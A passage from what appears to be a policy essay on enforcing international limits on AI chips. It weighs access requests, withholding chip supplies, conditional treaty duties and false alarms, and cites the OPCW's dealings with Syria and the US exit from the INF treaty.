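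If the margin is too large, other states can ask for more access. This works best when the request is narrow, such as a visit to one warehouse or the scrap certificates for 3,000 chips, and when the requesting states offer the same access. The OPCW's experience suggests that requests alone achieve little with a hostile government. In 2020 its council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open questions. Syria did neither, and its position did not change after members suspended some of its rights in 2021.

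Withholding chips puts more pressure on a country that depends on imports, but it is a blunt response to a weak suspicion. If suppliers cut off every state with a 10% chance of a hidden cluster, nine out of ten of those states would be innocent. They might start smuggling, which would make the records worse. Withholding chips seems easier to justify after a state has refused several specific visits than after an inconclusive search. Suppliers could start by delaying large orders.

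States can also make their duties conditional, so that each must keep to its limits only while the body can confirm the other's compliance. This protects a state from being the only one to comply, and two powerful rivals may not accept anything else. The United States set a nuclear precedent in 2019, when it left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned one. Baker judges that the Americans probably discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage, although they made the accusation about five years after the missile's development began.

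False alarms could cause an agreement of this kind to collapse even when both states are complying. If each of two honest states has a 5% chance of a false alarm every year, there is a 64% chance of at least one in ten years. Inspectors should therefore visit quickly after an alarm, before either state is released from any duty, and any release should be proportionate to the remaining uncertainty. For example, if the international body cannot account for 20,000 of one state's chips, the other state might be allowed to run 20,000 of its own outside the limits until the missing chips are found.
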